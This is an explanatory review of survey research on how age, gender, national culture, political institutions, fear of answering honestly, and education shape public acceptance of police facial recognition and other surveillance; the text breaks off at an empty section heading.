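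Repeating a survey in different years offers clues but cannot fully separate the effects of age, generation and the time of the survey, because a person's age is always the survey year minus their birth year. A sudden jump in opinion suggests an event rather than ageing, which is gradual, and researchers can check whether the same jump occurred in places the event did not affect. A panel study, which questions the same people each time, shows whether opinion shifted because people changed their minds or because newcomers replaced them. But police facial recognition is too recent for anyone to have followed people's views of it from youth into old age, and Offerman and colleagues note that few studies of attitudes to technology can identify generational effects.

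If young voters in Morning Consult's surveys really did move closer to older voters between 2019 and 2025, ageing alone cannot explain the change, because both ageing and an event that affected every age equally would have left the gap the same. Either something in those six years changed young people's minds more than other people's, or the new young voters differed from those they replaced. The second explanation is possible because anyone aged 18 to 23 in 2025 had been too young to vote in 2019. Some of the convergence may be chance, however, because young voters made up only part of each sample.

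The effect of events is easier to isolate over shorter periods. Londoners' support for using live facial recognition to identify violent criminals fell by seven points in a year, while the mix of ages and generations barely changed. Unless the survey itself changed, the most likely cause is something that happened that year. MOPAC has published quarterly tables on live facial recognition since late 2024. If the age gap in those tables widens or narrows within a few years, the change will not be due to ageing.

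## Why do women and men sometimes judge the same camera differently?

Gender differences are harder to predict than age differences. In British polls, men are more likely than women to oppose police facial recognition. But when researchers in Seattle asked about a camera that filmed people crossing a university plaza, women objected more than men. Fear of violence could explain either result. A woman who fears attack may want police cameras for protection, but she may also worry that a man will use a camera to follow her.

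### A camera above a campus plaza

In *The Watcher and the Watched*, Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) put a high-definition camera on the roof of a University of Washington building. It sent live video of a plaza and its fountain to a 50-inch screen in an office just below. The screen covered a window with almost the same view, because the team also wanted to know whether a screen could be as good for office workers as a real window. The team did not use the camera for security or run software to identify people.

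The team surveyed 750 passers-by from a table in the plaza. More than half of the respondents were aged 18 to 25. The questionnaire included information about the camera and a warning that faces and gestures were recognisable.

| Response | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Surprised to learn about the live display | 61% | 43% |
| The display violates my privacy | 17% | 27% |
| The display is troubling | 17% | 31% |
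| "Not all right" to show it in an office with a window in the building | 19% | 28% |
| "Not all right" in a flat half a mile away | 37% | 59% |
| "Not all right" in a flat in Tokyo | 35% | 57% |
| "Not all right" in millions of homes worldwide | 33% | 54% |

All of these differences were too large to put down to chance. Most women, like most men, still saw no violation of privacy in the display itself. Women also didn't seem to have a broader idea of what is private than men did. In later interviews, everyone who was asked said a handwritten diary was private, and 93% of both men and women said the same diary was public once its owner put it online.

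A large sign announcing the camera would have satisfied many of the objectors. Among the 165 people who saw a violation, 72% wanted a law restricting such displays, but only 36% (about 8% of everyone surveyed) thought their privacy would still be violated with the sign in place. Women were no more likely than men to think this.

Recording made only a small difference in the survey. Among the third of respondents who read that the university was recording the video, 28% saw a violation, compared with 22% of the third who read that it was not and 20% of the third who read nothing about recording. Answers to the other questions did not detectably differ between the groups. In the interviews, however, the same people judged the live display and then the idea of recording it. Objections rose from 13% to 60% among men in the plaza, and from 42% to 93% among women. Hearing both questions probably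 drew people's attention to the contrast, so the interviews may overstate how much recording matters to someone who walks past a camera.

### Watching and being watched

Friedman and colleagues interviewed 60 men and 60 women for about 20 minutes each. A quarter of them were in the plaza, in view of the camera. The others sat in the office as watchers. Some had the live screen in front of them, while others looked through the real window or faced a closed curtain and had to imagine a screen. Each of these four groups contained 15 men and 15 women.

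The clearest differences came when the interviewer asked about showing the live video in millions of homes. These are the shares who said it was not all right:

| Position | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| In the plaza, being watched | 40% | 50% |
| In the office, watching the live screen | 0% | 47% |
| At the real window, imagining a screen | 33% | 73% |
| Facing a curtain, imagining a screen | 47% | 73% |

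Men objected much less when watching the live screen than when in the plaza, and the same was true across all seven questions about where the video might appear. Friedman and colleagues had expected something like this, since people who benefit from a practice tend to defend it. They were surprised that women objected about equally in both situations.

Men who only imagined the screen objected about as much as men in the plaza, so thinking of themselves as watchers was not enough to change their answers. Perhaps men with the live screen objected less because they enjoyed the view or saw how harmless the footage looked. Yet they were about as likely as men in the plaza to call the display a violation of privacy (23% compared with 21%). Some of them must have thought that the display violated people's privacy but that showing the footage to millions was all right.

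It is less certain that women's views stayed the same. With about 15 women in each group, the three-point difference between watchers and watched has a margin of error of roughly 36 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a large change. On this question, the men's shift was 37 points larger than the women's, but with a margin of error of about 44 points. The study therefore gives good evidence that watching the screen went with fewer objections among men, and much weaker evidence that women reacted differently. The sample was also young, with nine in ten interviewees aged 18 to 25. Friedman, Hook and colleagues repeated the study on a Swedish campus in *Personlig integritet*, but 30 interviews were too few to settle the matter.

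### Does a feeling of vulnerability explain women's objections?

Friedman and colleagues suggested that women feel more vulnerable than men, both physically and psychologically, and bring this concern to more of their roles. Their main example was stalking. A woman watching the screen might object because she knows how it would feel to be the woman in the plaza.

The reasons women gave in the interviews only modestly support this. Among women at the live screen, 61% of objections appealed to informed consent, mostly because nobody had told the people in the plaza about the camera. Only 8% mentioned psychological harm, and none mentioned physical harm. Women in the plaza cited consent in 31% of their objections, psychological harm in 20% and physical harm in 7%. *Coding Manual for "The Watcher and The Watched"* (Friedman, Kahn and colleagues, 2005) includes a code for stalking within a category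 of general appeals to people's welfare, but that whole category accounted for at most 3% of women's objections, whether at the screen or in the plaza. These women talked much more about consent than about danger, though people may feel vulnerable without saying so.

In the survey, the gap between women and men was 22 points for both the flat half a mile away and the one in Tokyo, but only nine for the office with a window. If women mainly feared that a viewer would come and find them, the gap should have been wider for the nearby flat than for the one in Tokyo, so fear of a physical attack cannot explain the whole difference. Women may also have disliked the idea of strangers looking at them for no good reason, wherever the strangers were. Friedman suggested in the University of Washington's summary of the study that people trusted the university as a benevolent community, which would help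 to explain why both men and women objected less to screens on campus.

Some interviewees thought about who could reach them. One found a viewer in Tokyo "not quite as creepy as the guy on University Ave." In the survey, people whose answers varied with the location were more likely to object to viewing from one nearby flat (80%) than from thousands of homes in the same city (66%). One possible reason, based on the interviews, is that more viewers meant more people who could help in an emergency, so a widely watched camera could seem protective even if it had no security purpose.

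### Protection from attack or a means of stalking

Whether people who fear for their safety welcome a camera depends on who controls it and how they can use it. For *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!*, He, Ma and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 33 young women in China who lived alone. Participants feared hidden cameras and digital harassment, but relied on their own smart cameras and doorbells as "digital guardians". They also worried that these devices would create new privacy risks. Some saw state cameras in streets and subways as protection, although state biometric systems were also among the threats identified in the workshops. Official cameras can also be used for stalking, as when American police officers have used number-plate readers to track women.

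Such attitudes might help to explain why, in the four-country survey, women in China were more accepting of facial recognition than men, after adjustment for other factors. But the workshops included no men, so we cannot tell from them whether women value this protection more than men do. These attitudes also don't easily explain the survey's result in Germany, where men were more accepting. Yet an earlier telephone survey of 2,176 Germans, which Kostka and colleagues cite, found women more accepting of surveillance policies. The phrase "surveillance policies" may have made people think of security, while "facial recognition" also covers unlocking a phone. If that explains the difference, women's fears would lead them to favour some forms of surveillance without making them keener on the technology in general.

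Another way to test the protection explanation is to ask how many mistakes people would accept. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), respondents judged software that screens air or sea passengers. The number of false alarms women considered best was 28.8% higher than men's. For sea travel, the men's figure was about 19, so the women's would be about 25. Women may have been more willing to inconvenience innocent travellers for safety. However, the number of correct alerts in the scenario had no detectable effect on people's answers, which is odd if they were weighing mistakes against protection.

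In the Ipsos poll, 36% of women and 19% of men felt unsafe walking alone in their area after dark. Yet almost identical shares, 55% of women and 54% of men, said that live facial recognition vans on their high street would make them feel safer. This counts against the idea that women's greater fear makes them much keener on the vans, but not against a smaller effect. If people who feel unsafe after dark were 20 points more likely than others to find the vans reassuring, women's greater fear would produce a gap of only about three points (0.17 × 20), which a poll of that size could easily miss.

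In the Home Office survey, men were detectably more opposed than women to crowd scanning when police used the van to look for suspects, but not when they used it to look for vulnerable people. Men might object more to the search for suspects because police arrest more men than women. But that would not explain why men were more willing than women to accept officers' phone checks, which men would presumably also face more often.

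Perhaps some women mind an officer stopping them and photographing their face more than they mind a van scanning faces from a distance. The Home Office has not published people's reasons, so this is a guess. Researchers could test it by describing the same phone check to everyone but randomly varying whether the officer is alone, whether the officer is a man or a woman, and whether the phone keeps the photograph. If feeling vulnerable explains the gender gap, the gap should be widest when the officer is a man, he is alone, and his phone keeps the photograph.

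### More worry but equal acceptance in Japan

Women can also worry more about a technology without being less willing to accept it. Ho, Mantello and Vuong (2024), in *Emotional AI in education and toys*, surveyed 1,000 men and 1,000 women in Japan online in March 2022. They described classroom cameras that read pupils' expressions to work out their emotions and attention, and toys that judge a child's mood from their voice. Neither is a police technology, and the toys do not use cameras. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these average results:

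| Statement, in brief | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Schools: I would be comfortable with this | 2.93 | 2.88 |
| Schools: it may work less well for some groups of children | 3.49 | 3.67 |
| Schools: the data might be used against the child | 3.41 | 3.58 |
| Schools: I am concerned about accuracy | 3.46 | 3.57 |
| Toys: I would be comfortable with this | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| Toys: this is too much scrutiny of my child's emotions | 3.13 | 3.24 |
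| Toys: I am concerned about accuracy | 3.36 | 3.45 |

Women worried more than men about privacy, accuracy and bias in both settings, but the differences were small. The gap was largest for bias in schools, and even there a randomly chosen woman would be more worried than a randomly chosen man only about 56% of the time, leaving ties aside. Women and men did not differ significantly in how comfortable they were with the technology, although the researchers had predicted that men would be more accepting.

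Ho and colleagues use moral foundations theory to explain women's greater worry. According to the theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop, people judge right and wrong largely through quick intuitions about a few basic matters, such as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Earlier research had found that women, on average, care more than men about harm, fairness and purity. A woman might therefore react more strongly to software that misjudges some children, because misjudging them seems harmful and unfair.

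The Japanese results fit this account but barely test it. Ho and colleagues measured worries about the technology, not how much each person cared about harm, fairness or purity in general. Women might worry more for other reasons, for example if they spend more time looking after children. The survey recorded age, income, education and region, but not whether respondents were parents. A better test would measure people's moral concerns separately, then check whether women and men who care equally about harm and fairness are equally worried about the technology.

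The theory also does little to explain acceptance. In Ho and colleagues' regression, which held other answers constant, people who worried about bias were slightly more comfortable with the technology, the opposite of what the researchers expected. People who found classroom monitoring dystopian were less comfortable, but comfort fell by only 0.11 points for each extra point of agreement that it was dystopian. Women scored 0.17 points higher than men on that worry, which would lower their comfort by only about 0.02 points. Including their worries about bias, misuse of data and accuracy hardly changes the result.

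Believing that the technology would make schools safer mattered much more. Each extra point of agreement with this belief went with a rise of 0.42 points in comfort. Men and women agreed with it almost equally, averaging 3.09 and 3.07. Because they agreed about the benefit that mattered most, they could be equally comfortable with the technology while having different worries about it.

### Do women choose the middle answers?

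Men and women in Japan gave almost the same average answer about school safety, but a statistical test found a significant difference between them. The test compares how many people chose each of the five answers, not just the averages. Women's answers were less spread out than men's, as they were on nearly every question, and this is a more likely explanation than Ho and colleagues' conclusion that women were less positive. If women avoid the ends of the scale, researchers could mistake that habit for a difference in opinion.

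The Ipsos poll shows something similar in England and Wales:

| Police use of facial recognition | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 18% | 13% |
| Tend to support | 40% | 44% |
| Neither support nor oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Tend to oppose | 12% | 13% |
| Strongly oppose | 9% | 3% |
| Don't know | 1% | 6% |

Women were less likely than men to choose either extreme and more likely to say that they did not know, but they were hardly more likely to choose the exact middle. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since 62% of men and 42% of women had heard or read at least a fair amount about police use of the technology.

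A tendency to avoid extreme answers cannot by itself explain why fewer women opposed the technology, because a woman who chose "tend to oppose" instead of "strongly oppose" would still count as an opponent. Men's greater opposition came entirely from those who strongly opposed the technology. More men (20%) than women (14%) opposed the government's plan for 40 more vans, and here the gap was too large to attribute to chance. Similar shares of men and women answered that they did not know, so undecided women cannot explain this gap.

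The undecided matter more on the general question. If every woman who answered "don't know" had opposed police use, women would have been about as opposed as men. If they had split as other women did, a gap of about five points would have remained. Pollsters could test this by giving undecided people a short, neutral description of the technology and then asking which way they lean.

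## Do countries differ because of cultural values, or because of institutions and history?

In the 2019 four-country survey, Kostka and colleagues found that people in China accepted facial recognition far more often than people in Germany, with Britain and the United States in between. The countries may have different values, but their citizens also live under different governments, follow different news and run different risks when they answer a survey. The evidence favours these political conditions over values, though much of it comes from China, where it is hardest to know what people think.

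### What each explanation predicts

The cultural explanation usually contrasts individualism with collectivism, a distinction the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare countries. Individualists put independence, privacy and responsibility for oneself first, while collectivists give more weight to solidarity, duty and social harmony. Scholars tend to describe the United States and Western Europe as individualist and much of Asia, Africa and Latin America as collectivist. On this view, a pedestrian in China accepts a camera because it protects everyone, and a pedestrian in Germany objects because it intrudes on the individual.

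Countries may differ for political reasons. People who trust their government expect it to use cameras properly. A government that controls the media can stop its citizens from hearing about abuses. People who remember a secret police force may be warier of new technology, and people who fear the authorities may tell a pollster that they approve when they don't.

The two explanations overlap, because a society's values influence its laws and its laws influence its values. Countries that score as individualist also tend to be liberal democracies, so comparing national averages cannot easily separate them. But they do predict different things. If values matter most, people with different values should disagree about surveillance even under the same government. If political conditions matter most, opinion should move when trust, laws or news coverage change, and countries with similar values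 could differ widely. (Neither explanation settles whether surveillance can be right in one country and wrong in another.)

### Traffic cameras in China, Europe and the United States

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Eyes on the Road*, asked 601 people to rate three kinds of traffic surveillance. In the conventional system, human operators watch the video and report accidents. In the AI-enhanced system, software detects accidents and rule violations and identifies the vehicles and pedestrians involved. The third system adds public shaming by recognising offenders' faces and displaying their photographs, names and ID details on a roadside screen, as authorities in China have done with jaywalkers.

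Every respondent rated all three systems on four statements, including "I like this system" and "Such systems should be illegal". Scores run from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more acceptance. These are the averages, adjusted for age and gender:

| System | China | Europe | US | China minus Europe | China minus US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
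| AI-enhanced | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 | 1.04 | 1.30 |
| AI with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 | 1.76 | 1.59 |

The three regions were almost equally accepting of conventional cameras. Adding AI lowered acceptance by about one point in Europe and the US but not in China. Shaming widened the gap between China and the other two regions, especially Europe. Even in China, people accepted shaming slightly less than AI alone.

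Wang and colleagues also report the gaps as effect sizes (Cohen's *d*), which divide a difference by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.8 is large. Between China and Europe, the effect size was 1.04 for AI-enhanced cameras and 1.76 with shaming. Between China and the US, it was 1.30 and 1.58. These numbers almost equal the gaps in the table, so the spread must have been about one point. It was probably the spread left after the model allowed for some people rating every system more favourably than others do. Using the full spread would make the effect sizes smaller, but a gap of 1.76 points on a seven-point scale is still substantial.

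If collectivism made people more willing to be watched, Chinese respondents should have been more accepting of conventional cameras too. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary traffic cameras have become familiar everywhere, while AI is a larger part of daily life in China, from payments to policing. But they didn't measure familiarity or values, so a narrower cultural explanation could still be right, in which values might matter only when a system singles out individuals. Beliefs about how well the technology works may also matter, since Chinese respondents considered the AI systems more capable and less risky than the other two groups did.

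The descriptions also differed in more than the use of AI. The human operators looked for accidents, but the software also looked for offenders. So Europeans and Americans may have objected to enforcement or to being identified, rather than to AI itself.

The finding about conventional cameras may not hold more widely. Wang and colleagues recruited some respondents through snowball sampling, in which participants pass a survey on to people they know, and offered the questionnaire only in English and Chinese. In the World Values Survey, which Kostka and colleagues cite, 43% of people in China were definitely in favour of letting the government use video cameras to watch people in public places, compared with 35% in Britain and 26% in Germany. Views of conventional cameras may therefore differ between countries when the question is about the government rather than traffic.

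### Why a national average is a poor guide to a person's values

Even if collectivist countries are more accepting of surveillance, collectivist people may not be. In this invented example, country A is both more collectivist and more accepting than country B:

| | Share who are collectivists | Collectivists who accept cameras | Individualists who accept cameras | Everyone who accepts cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
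| Country A | 70% | 67% | 77% | 70% |
| Country B | 30% | 43% | 53% | 50% |

Assuming that a pattern among countries also holds among individuals is called the ecological fallacy. For example, collectivists might be less accepting of surveillance cameras than individualists in each of two countries, while something else, such as more trustworthy police, makes everyone in the more collectivist country more accepting. A researcher who saw only the national figures might conclude that collectivism leads people to accept cameras, when the opposite could be true.

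Kao and Sapp (2022), in *The effect of cultural values and institutional trust on public perceptions*, avoided this mistake by measuring individuals' values within one country. In 2019 they surveyed 2,202 members of an American online panel, with about a third answering questions on each of three uses of government monitoring: local policing, public health and homeland security. The first two uses involved monitoring electronic communications and the third involved tracking boats, so the study does not cover cameras.

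Their abstract reports that individualism and collectivism both intensify concern about privacy, but in their results only more individualist people were more worried about it. These people were also less confident that the government would treat women and minorities fairly. More collectivist people were more confident of fair treatment. They were also less worried about privacy when the purpose was policing or homeland security, though not clearly so for public health. People with different values therefore had different worries even though they lived under the same government, as the cultural explanation predicts.

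Values were less closely connected with support. Kao and Sapp report these correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| Correlation with support for monitoring | Policing | Public health | Homeland security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.03 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Collectivism | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trust in the agencies | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Individualists were no less supportive than other people, despite their worries. Collectivists were more supportive, but they also trusted the agencies more. If that trust were the only link between collectivism and support, the correlations in the second row would be about 0.33, 0.45 and 0.26, close to the real ones. In Kao and Sapp's full model, collectivism likewise has almost no effect on support once trust is included.

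Culture could still matter if collectivist values lead people to trust the government, since trust would then mediate culture's effect on support for surveillance. The measures also overlap. Agreeing that the government "interferes far too much in our everyday lives" is as much a political opinion as a cultural value. Saying that you trust agencies to use a system is also close to saying that you support it, so the correlations between trust and support are probably too high.

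People who worried more about privacy also supported monitoring more, which is another reason to doubt the quality of the answers. Kao and Sapp suggest that these worries were practical rather than moral, but careless respondents who agreed with everything could produce the same result.

Individualism and collectivism were also almost unrelated to each other, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.11. Many Americans must have held both sets of values, or neither, so placing a whole country on a single scale from individualist to collectivist can be misleading. Thompson and colleagues (2020), whose work Kao and Sapp summarise, compared individualist Australia with collectivist Sri Lanka. In both countries, people accepted government surveillance more if they trusted the government and thought surveillance was needed.

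Opinion also varies within China. Local governments there have tested social credit systems, which monitor people and reward or punish them according to how trustworthy they seem. *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre that studies the Chinese economy, reports that wealthy, educated and urban people are especially likely to support these systems, while Communist Party members are less likely to. SCCEI suggests that advantaged city dwellers see the systems as reinforcing rules that already favour them, while people with middling ties to the state resent the extra scrutiny. Shared national values cannot explain these differences within one country.

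### How Western countries differ from one another

Sweden and the United States are both usually classed as individualist, but people on their campuses reacted differently to the same kind of camera. In 2005, two master's students in Stockholm repeated an American study of a camera that showed passers-by live on a screen in a nearby office. *Storebror ser dig* (2006), a press release from Stockholm's Royal Institute of Technology (KTH), reports that nearly half of the Swedes considered the camera an intrusion on privacy, compared with about a quarter of the Americans. With 350 Swedes surveyed, chance would rarely produce such a gap. Friedman and colleagues also found a smaller difference between men and women in Sweden than in the United States.

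Kristina Höök, who supervised the students, had not expected the Swedes to object so much more than the Americans. After reading the interviews, she concluded that Swedes trust the authorities more and expect the law to protect their privacy, whereas Americans expect little protection. If she is right, trust can increase objections to a camera, because people feel let down when nobody has protected them from it. The students preferred a cultural explanation, noting that Swedes have a reputation for needing personal space and keeping strangers at a distance. A scale from individualism to collectivism would not capture that difference in values. With only 30 interviews in Sweden, neither explanation is secure.

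*The Swedish general public's attitudes towards the use of surveillance cameras* (Lahtinen, 2018) reported a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 90% were positive about cameras in public places and 72% wanted more of them. Three quarters did not think that cameras in streets and squares invaded their privacy, according to *Nine out of ten Swedes back CCTV in public places* (The Local, 2018).

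The contrast with the campus study is partly due to the cameras' different purposes, since the campus camera did nothing to prevent crime. But politicians had also changed their approach. In *From privacy to protection*, Hansen Löfstrand analysed two decades of Swedish government documents, political speeches and interviews with police officials. She found that policymakers who had once treated cameras as a threat to privacy came to present them as protection. Whether politicians led public opinion or followed it, Sweden's traditional reluctance to use cameras was not a fixed national value.

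Britain, Australia and the United States are also supposed to have similar values. Ritchie, Cartledge and colleagues (2021), in *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology*, surveyed 3,124 people in these countries around the start of 2020. They had planned to include China but could not reach respondents there through the recruitment websites they used. These are the shares who agreed with using facial recognition to track citizens:

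| Who does the tracking | US | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 32% | 24% | 20% |
| Government | 35% | 24% | 19% |
| Private companies | 28% | 13% | 10% |

Americans were the most willing to accept tracking, although they trusted the police less than Britons and Australians did to use the technology. This is hard to explain by either cultural values or institutions and history, because individualism and distrust of the police should, if anything, have made Americans less accepting.

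Recruitment may have produced some of the difference. All the Americans came from MTurk, a website that pays people to do small tasks, while the British and Australian samples also drew on other sources. Ritchie and colleagues discarded their MTurk answers from India, partly because respondents contradicted themselves. They screened the American answers for quality but may have missed some careless respondents.

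### Trust and memories of surveillance

Ritchie and colleagues held focus groups in China, Britain and Australia. The 58 participants mostly accepted using facial recognition to find criminals but worried about privacy. In all three countries, they tended to trust their own government with the technology but not certain foreign ones. An Australian was comfortable with its use at home because they considered the justice system fair, but saw China as an emerging police state. A Chinese participant thought China "may be okay" but feared that the technology would deepen judicial bias in the United States. The participants' views depended on who would control the technology, not on a general liking or dislike of surveillance. However, two groups in each country are too few to represent a nation, and Chinese participants may have been reluctant to criticise their government in front of strangers.

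Larger surveys also connect acceptance with trust. Researchers in Berlin and St. Gallen surveyed people online in China, Germany, Britain and the United States, and held interviews in China and Germany. People were more willing to accept official use of facial recognition in public if they trusted the government, wanted central government to manage the technology and liked technology in general. Concern about privacy had the largest influence in all four countries. Kostka (2023), in *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts*, found that people who doubted the value of facial recognition, contact-tracing apps and social credit made up up to 10% of respondents in China, about 20% in Britain and the US, and 30% in Germany. People with less trust in their government were more likely to be doubters.

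These results show that trust matters within countries. Trust can explain the gap between China and Germany only if it is also higher in China, and people there may not feel free to say whether they trust the government.

The influence of memories of past surveillance is harder to assess. Biometric Update's *Study finds factors behind a society's acceptance of biometric surveillance* reports that Chinese and German interviewees both discussed privacy at length, and that the researchers were surprised the Chinese did so. Germans often referred to history, including the Nazi period and the East German dictatorship, but some were resigned, and one said that the government already "knows everything about me anyway".

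Living under a dictatorship does not seem to make people more opposed to surveillance. In the 2019 survey, some 15% of respondents in western Germany strongly opposed facial recognition, compared with 9% in the formerly communist east, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?* (2020). Genia Kostka, one of the researchers, said that many eastern Germans hoped the technology would bring more order and stability. The comparison is weaker because younger respondents could not remember East Germany. But surveys in 29 countries on several continents also found no clear link between a communist past and acceptance of government surveillance. Memories of dictatorship may supply the reasons people give for objecting to surveillance without making a whole population more likely to object.

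### When governments appeal to security

The 29-country results come from the International Social Survey Programme, which interviewed people between 2015 and 2018. Respondents first said whether their government should have the right to monitor e-mails and other online communication. A later question mentioned national security, then asked about collecting information on residents without their knowledge. Of the 22,443 people in the analysis, 33% were more accepting when the question mentioned security, 20% were less accepting and 47% gave the same answer.

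The difference depended on the political system. People in liberal democracies such as Sweden and Norway were more accepting of the measure linked to security, while people in Hungary, India and Turkey, which score lower on an index of liberal democracy, were less accepting of it. Perhaps people in a democracy associate "national security" with foreign attacks, while people in a less free country associate it with a campaign against the government's critics.

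The two questions also described different practices and always came in the same order. Some people may have disliked secret files more than e-mail monitoring, whatever the justification. Such a dislike cannot easily explain why the difference reversed between countries, unless people in less free countries have more reason to fear secret files, which would itself be a political explanation.

Appeals to national safety worked best in Scandinavia, where people are supposedly individualists. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if collectivism explained the differences, since such appeals should be most persuasive where people put the group first. However, the survey did not measure individuals' values. It also gives only limited support to an explanation based on trust, because people who had voted for the governing party were not clearly more receptive to the security justification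 than others.

### Media control and frank answers in China

Surveys in China have found that almost 80% of people support social credit systems, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*. Some may support them because they have heard only about the benefits. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) tested this in an experiment on 750 college students in three regions. Students who learned that the government could use the system for repression became less supportive.

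This is good evidence that media control can increase acceptance, at least among students. It also shows that fear did not determine all of their answers. If students had been saying only what seemed safe, a reminder of repression should have made them more likely to express support.

Other surveys suggest that Chinese respondents are willing to object to some forms of surveillance. In a nationally representative survey in 2018, 82% supported CCTV, 61% supported monitoring e-mail and the internet, and 53% supported gathering intelligence on everyone in the country. People who approved of everything out of caution would not have made these distinctions. Ritchie and colleagues cite a survey by a Beijing newspaper's think tank in which more than 80% opposed facial recognition in the city's commercial areas, though opposing a shop's cameras is probably safer than opposing the state's.

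Fear may still affect many answers. Researchers can estimate its influence with a list experiment. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half receive the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as one supporting the Communist Party. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 60% must agree with the sensitive one. Respondents don't have to say which statements they agree with, although agreeing with all or none of them reveals their view.

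In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, more than 90% of respondents supported the party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. The researchers treat even these lower figures as a maximum for actual support. Other list experiments in China have found less concealment. One in the World Values Survey found none, though critics argue that it offered too little anonymity. Another confirmed that most people trusted the central government but found that some exaggerated their trust.

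Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on surveillance itself. Criticising a camera is probably less dangerous than criticising the party, so people may exaggerate their support less. But in the 2019 survey, acceptance of government use was only 13 points higher in China than in Germany, a gap that would disappear if 13 in every 100 Chinese respondents had falsely said they accepted it. The gap in general acceptance was larger, so many more respondents would have had to hide their views to produce it, including their views on everyday uses that carry little political risk.

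Fear also doesn't fully explain the traffic camera results. If it had raised Chinese ratings of all three systems by the same amount, the gap with Europe would have been equally wide for each. Fear could explain the widening gap only if people were more afraid to criticise AI and public shaming than ordinary cameras.

When people are afraid to answer surveys honestly, political trust can look more or less important than it is, so researchers cannot correct for fear by assuming that it always has the same effect. Yang and Lü, who studied surveys of political trust in China, found that it is hard to predict whether dishonest answers will strengthen or weaken the relationships in a statistical model. If frightened people exaggerate both their trust and their support for surveillance, the two will seem more closely linked than they are. But if nearly everyone claims to trust the government, a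 real link may be hard to detect.

An online experiment with 4,507 people in mainland China covered eight forms of state digital surveillance and censorship. Some participants read about the repressive side of these practices, which made their attitudes more negative, but the effect was much larger when the questions described hypothetical situations than when they concerned real ones. People may have hidden their objections to what the government was really doing. They may also have talked themselves into accepting practices they could not change, as one Chinese interviewee in the four-country research seemed to do when saying that their information had leaked long before facial recognition arrived.

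## Does education make people more critical of surveillance?

In the Home Office survey, graduates in England and Wales were more likely than other people to oppose police facial recognition. But in the German part of the 2019 four-country survey, people with more education were more accepting of it. Outright opposition can also be more common among people with less education. In Ipsos' *Global citizens OK with government use of AI and facial recognition*, a survey of 19,106 adults in 26 countries, 19% of people with less education would ban governments from using these technologies under any circumstances, compared with 12% of people with a university education.

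Some of this conflict comes from differences in method. The Home Office compared raw answers about the police. Kostka and colleagues asked about facial recognition in general and compared people with similar incomes and beliefs, so their estimate leaves out any effect education has through those beliefs. In Germany, high earners had 41% lower odds of accepting facial recognition than low earners, so if 40% of low earners accepted it, about 28% of high earners would. Educated people usually earn more, so the effects of education and income may partly cancel out.

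The wording probably matters too. In the earlier German telephone survey, people with less education were more accepting of surveillance policies. Kostka and colleagues suggest that German attitudes may have changed as news coverage grew, but the difference in wording is at least as likely an explanation.

### What a degree can stand for

A degree is a rough sign of several things that could affect a person's opinion, and they don't all point the same way:

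| What a degree may indicate | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Higher income | Graduates accept more if they can afford the technology or have more property to protect. The gap disappears among people with equal incomes. |
| Social position | Graduates accept more because they are less likely to expect the police to stop them. |
| Political outlook | Graduates accept less if they are less authoritarian. The gap shrinks among people with similar politics. |
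| Technical knowledge | Graduates accept accurate systems more and faulty ones less. |
| Awareness of a particular use | Opinions differ mainly about uses that people have heard of, in a direction that depends on what they heard. |
| Practice in argument | Graduates distinguish more sharply between uses, without necessarily accepting fewer of them. |

University may produce these traits, or people who already have them may be more likely to go. Research on immigration has the same problem. Educated people tend to view immigration more favourably, but MIDEM's *More educated more pro immigration* (2025) questions the assumption that sending more people through higher education would spread that view.

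### Street cameras and private messages

Maineri, Achterberg and Luijkx (2022) found in *Switch on the Big Brother!* that education does not lower people's acceptance of every kind of surveillance, as it should if it made them critical of surveillance in general. Their analysis, also a chapter of Maineri's thesis, *Do you want cookies?*, covers 48,047 people in 33 European countries. Respondents said whether their government should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public areas, and whether it should have the right to monitor all e-mails and other information exchanged online.

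On a scale from 1 to 4, acceptance averaged 2.66 for cameras and 1.84 for online monitoring. Education made almost no difference to views of cameras. For online monitoring, acceptance fell by 0.04 points with each of seven steps up the educational scale, so the most educated people scored about 0.28 points lower than the least educated.

Maineri and colleagues then controlled for support for a strong leader who could ignore parliament and elections, which was less common among the educated, and for knowledge of institutions, measured by asking what is essential to democracy. Controlling for both roughly halved the education gap in attitudes to online monitoring, and knowledge accounted for more of the reduction.

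That measure of knowledge is also partly a measure of political values. Respondents scored higher if they considered civil rights essential to democracy and obedience to rulers not essential. Someone who gives the opposite answers may misunderstand democracy, but may also approve of obedience. The result therefore supports political outlook as an explanation at least as much as knowledge. Neither explains much of the difference between individuals, since all the measured factors together accounted for 4% of the variation in views of online monitoring and less than 1% in views of cameras.

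Graduates in England and Wales also seem to object to particular uses of cameras more than to cameras in general. According to the Home Office, they were less likely than others to accept live facial recognition at protests and in everyday places such as residential streets and schools. It reported no such difference for airports. Practice in argument could explain this pattern by helping people notice how a camera at a demonstration differs from one at passport control. A stronger commitment to the right to protest could also explain it.

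### Authoritarian and libertarian outlooks

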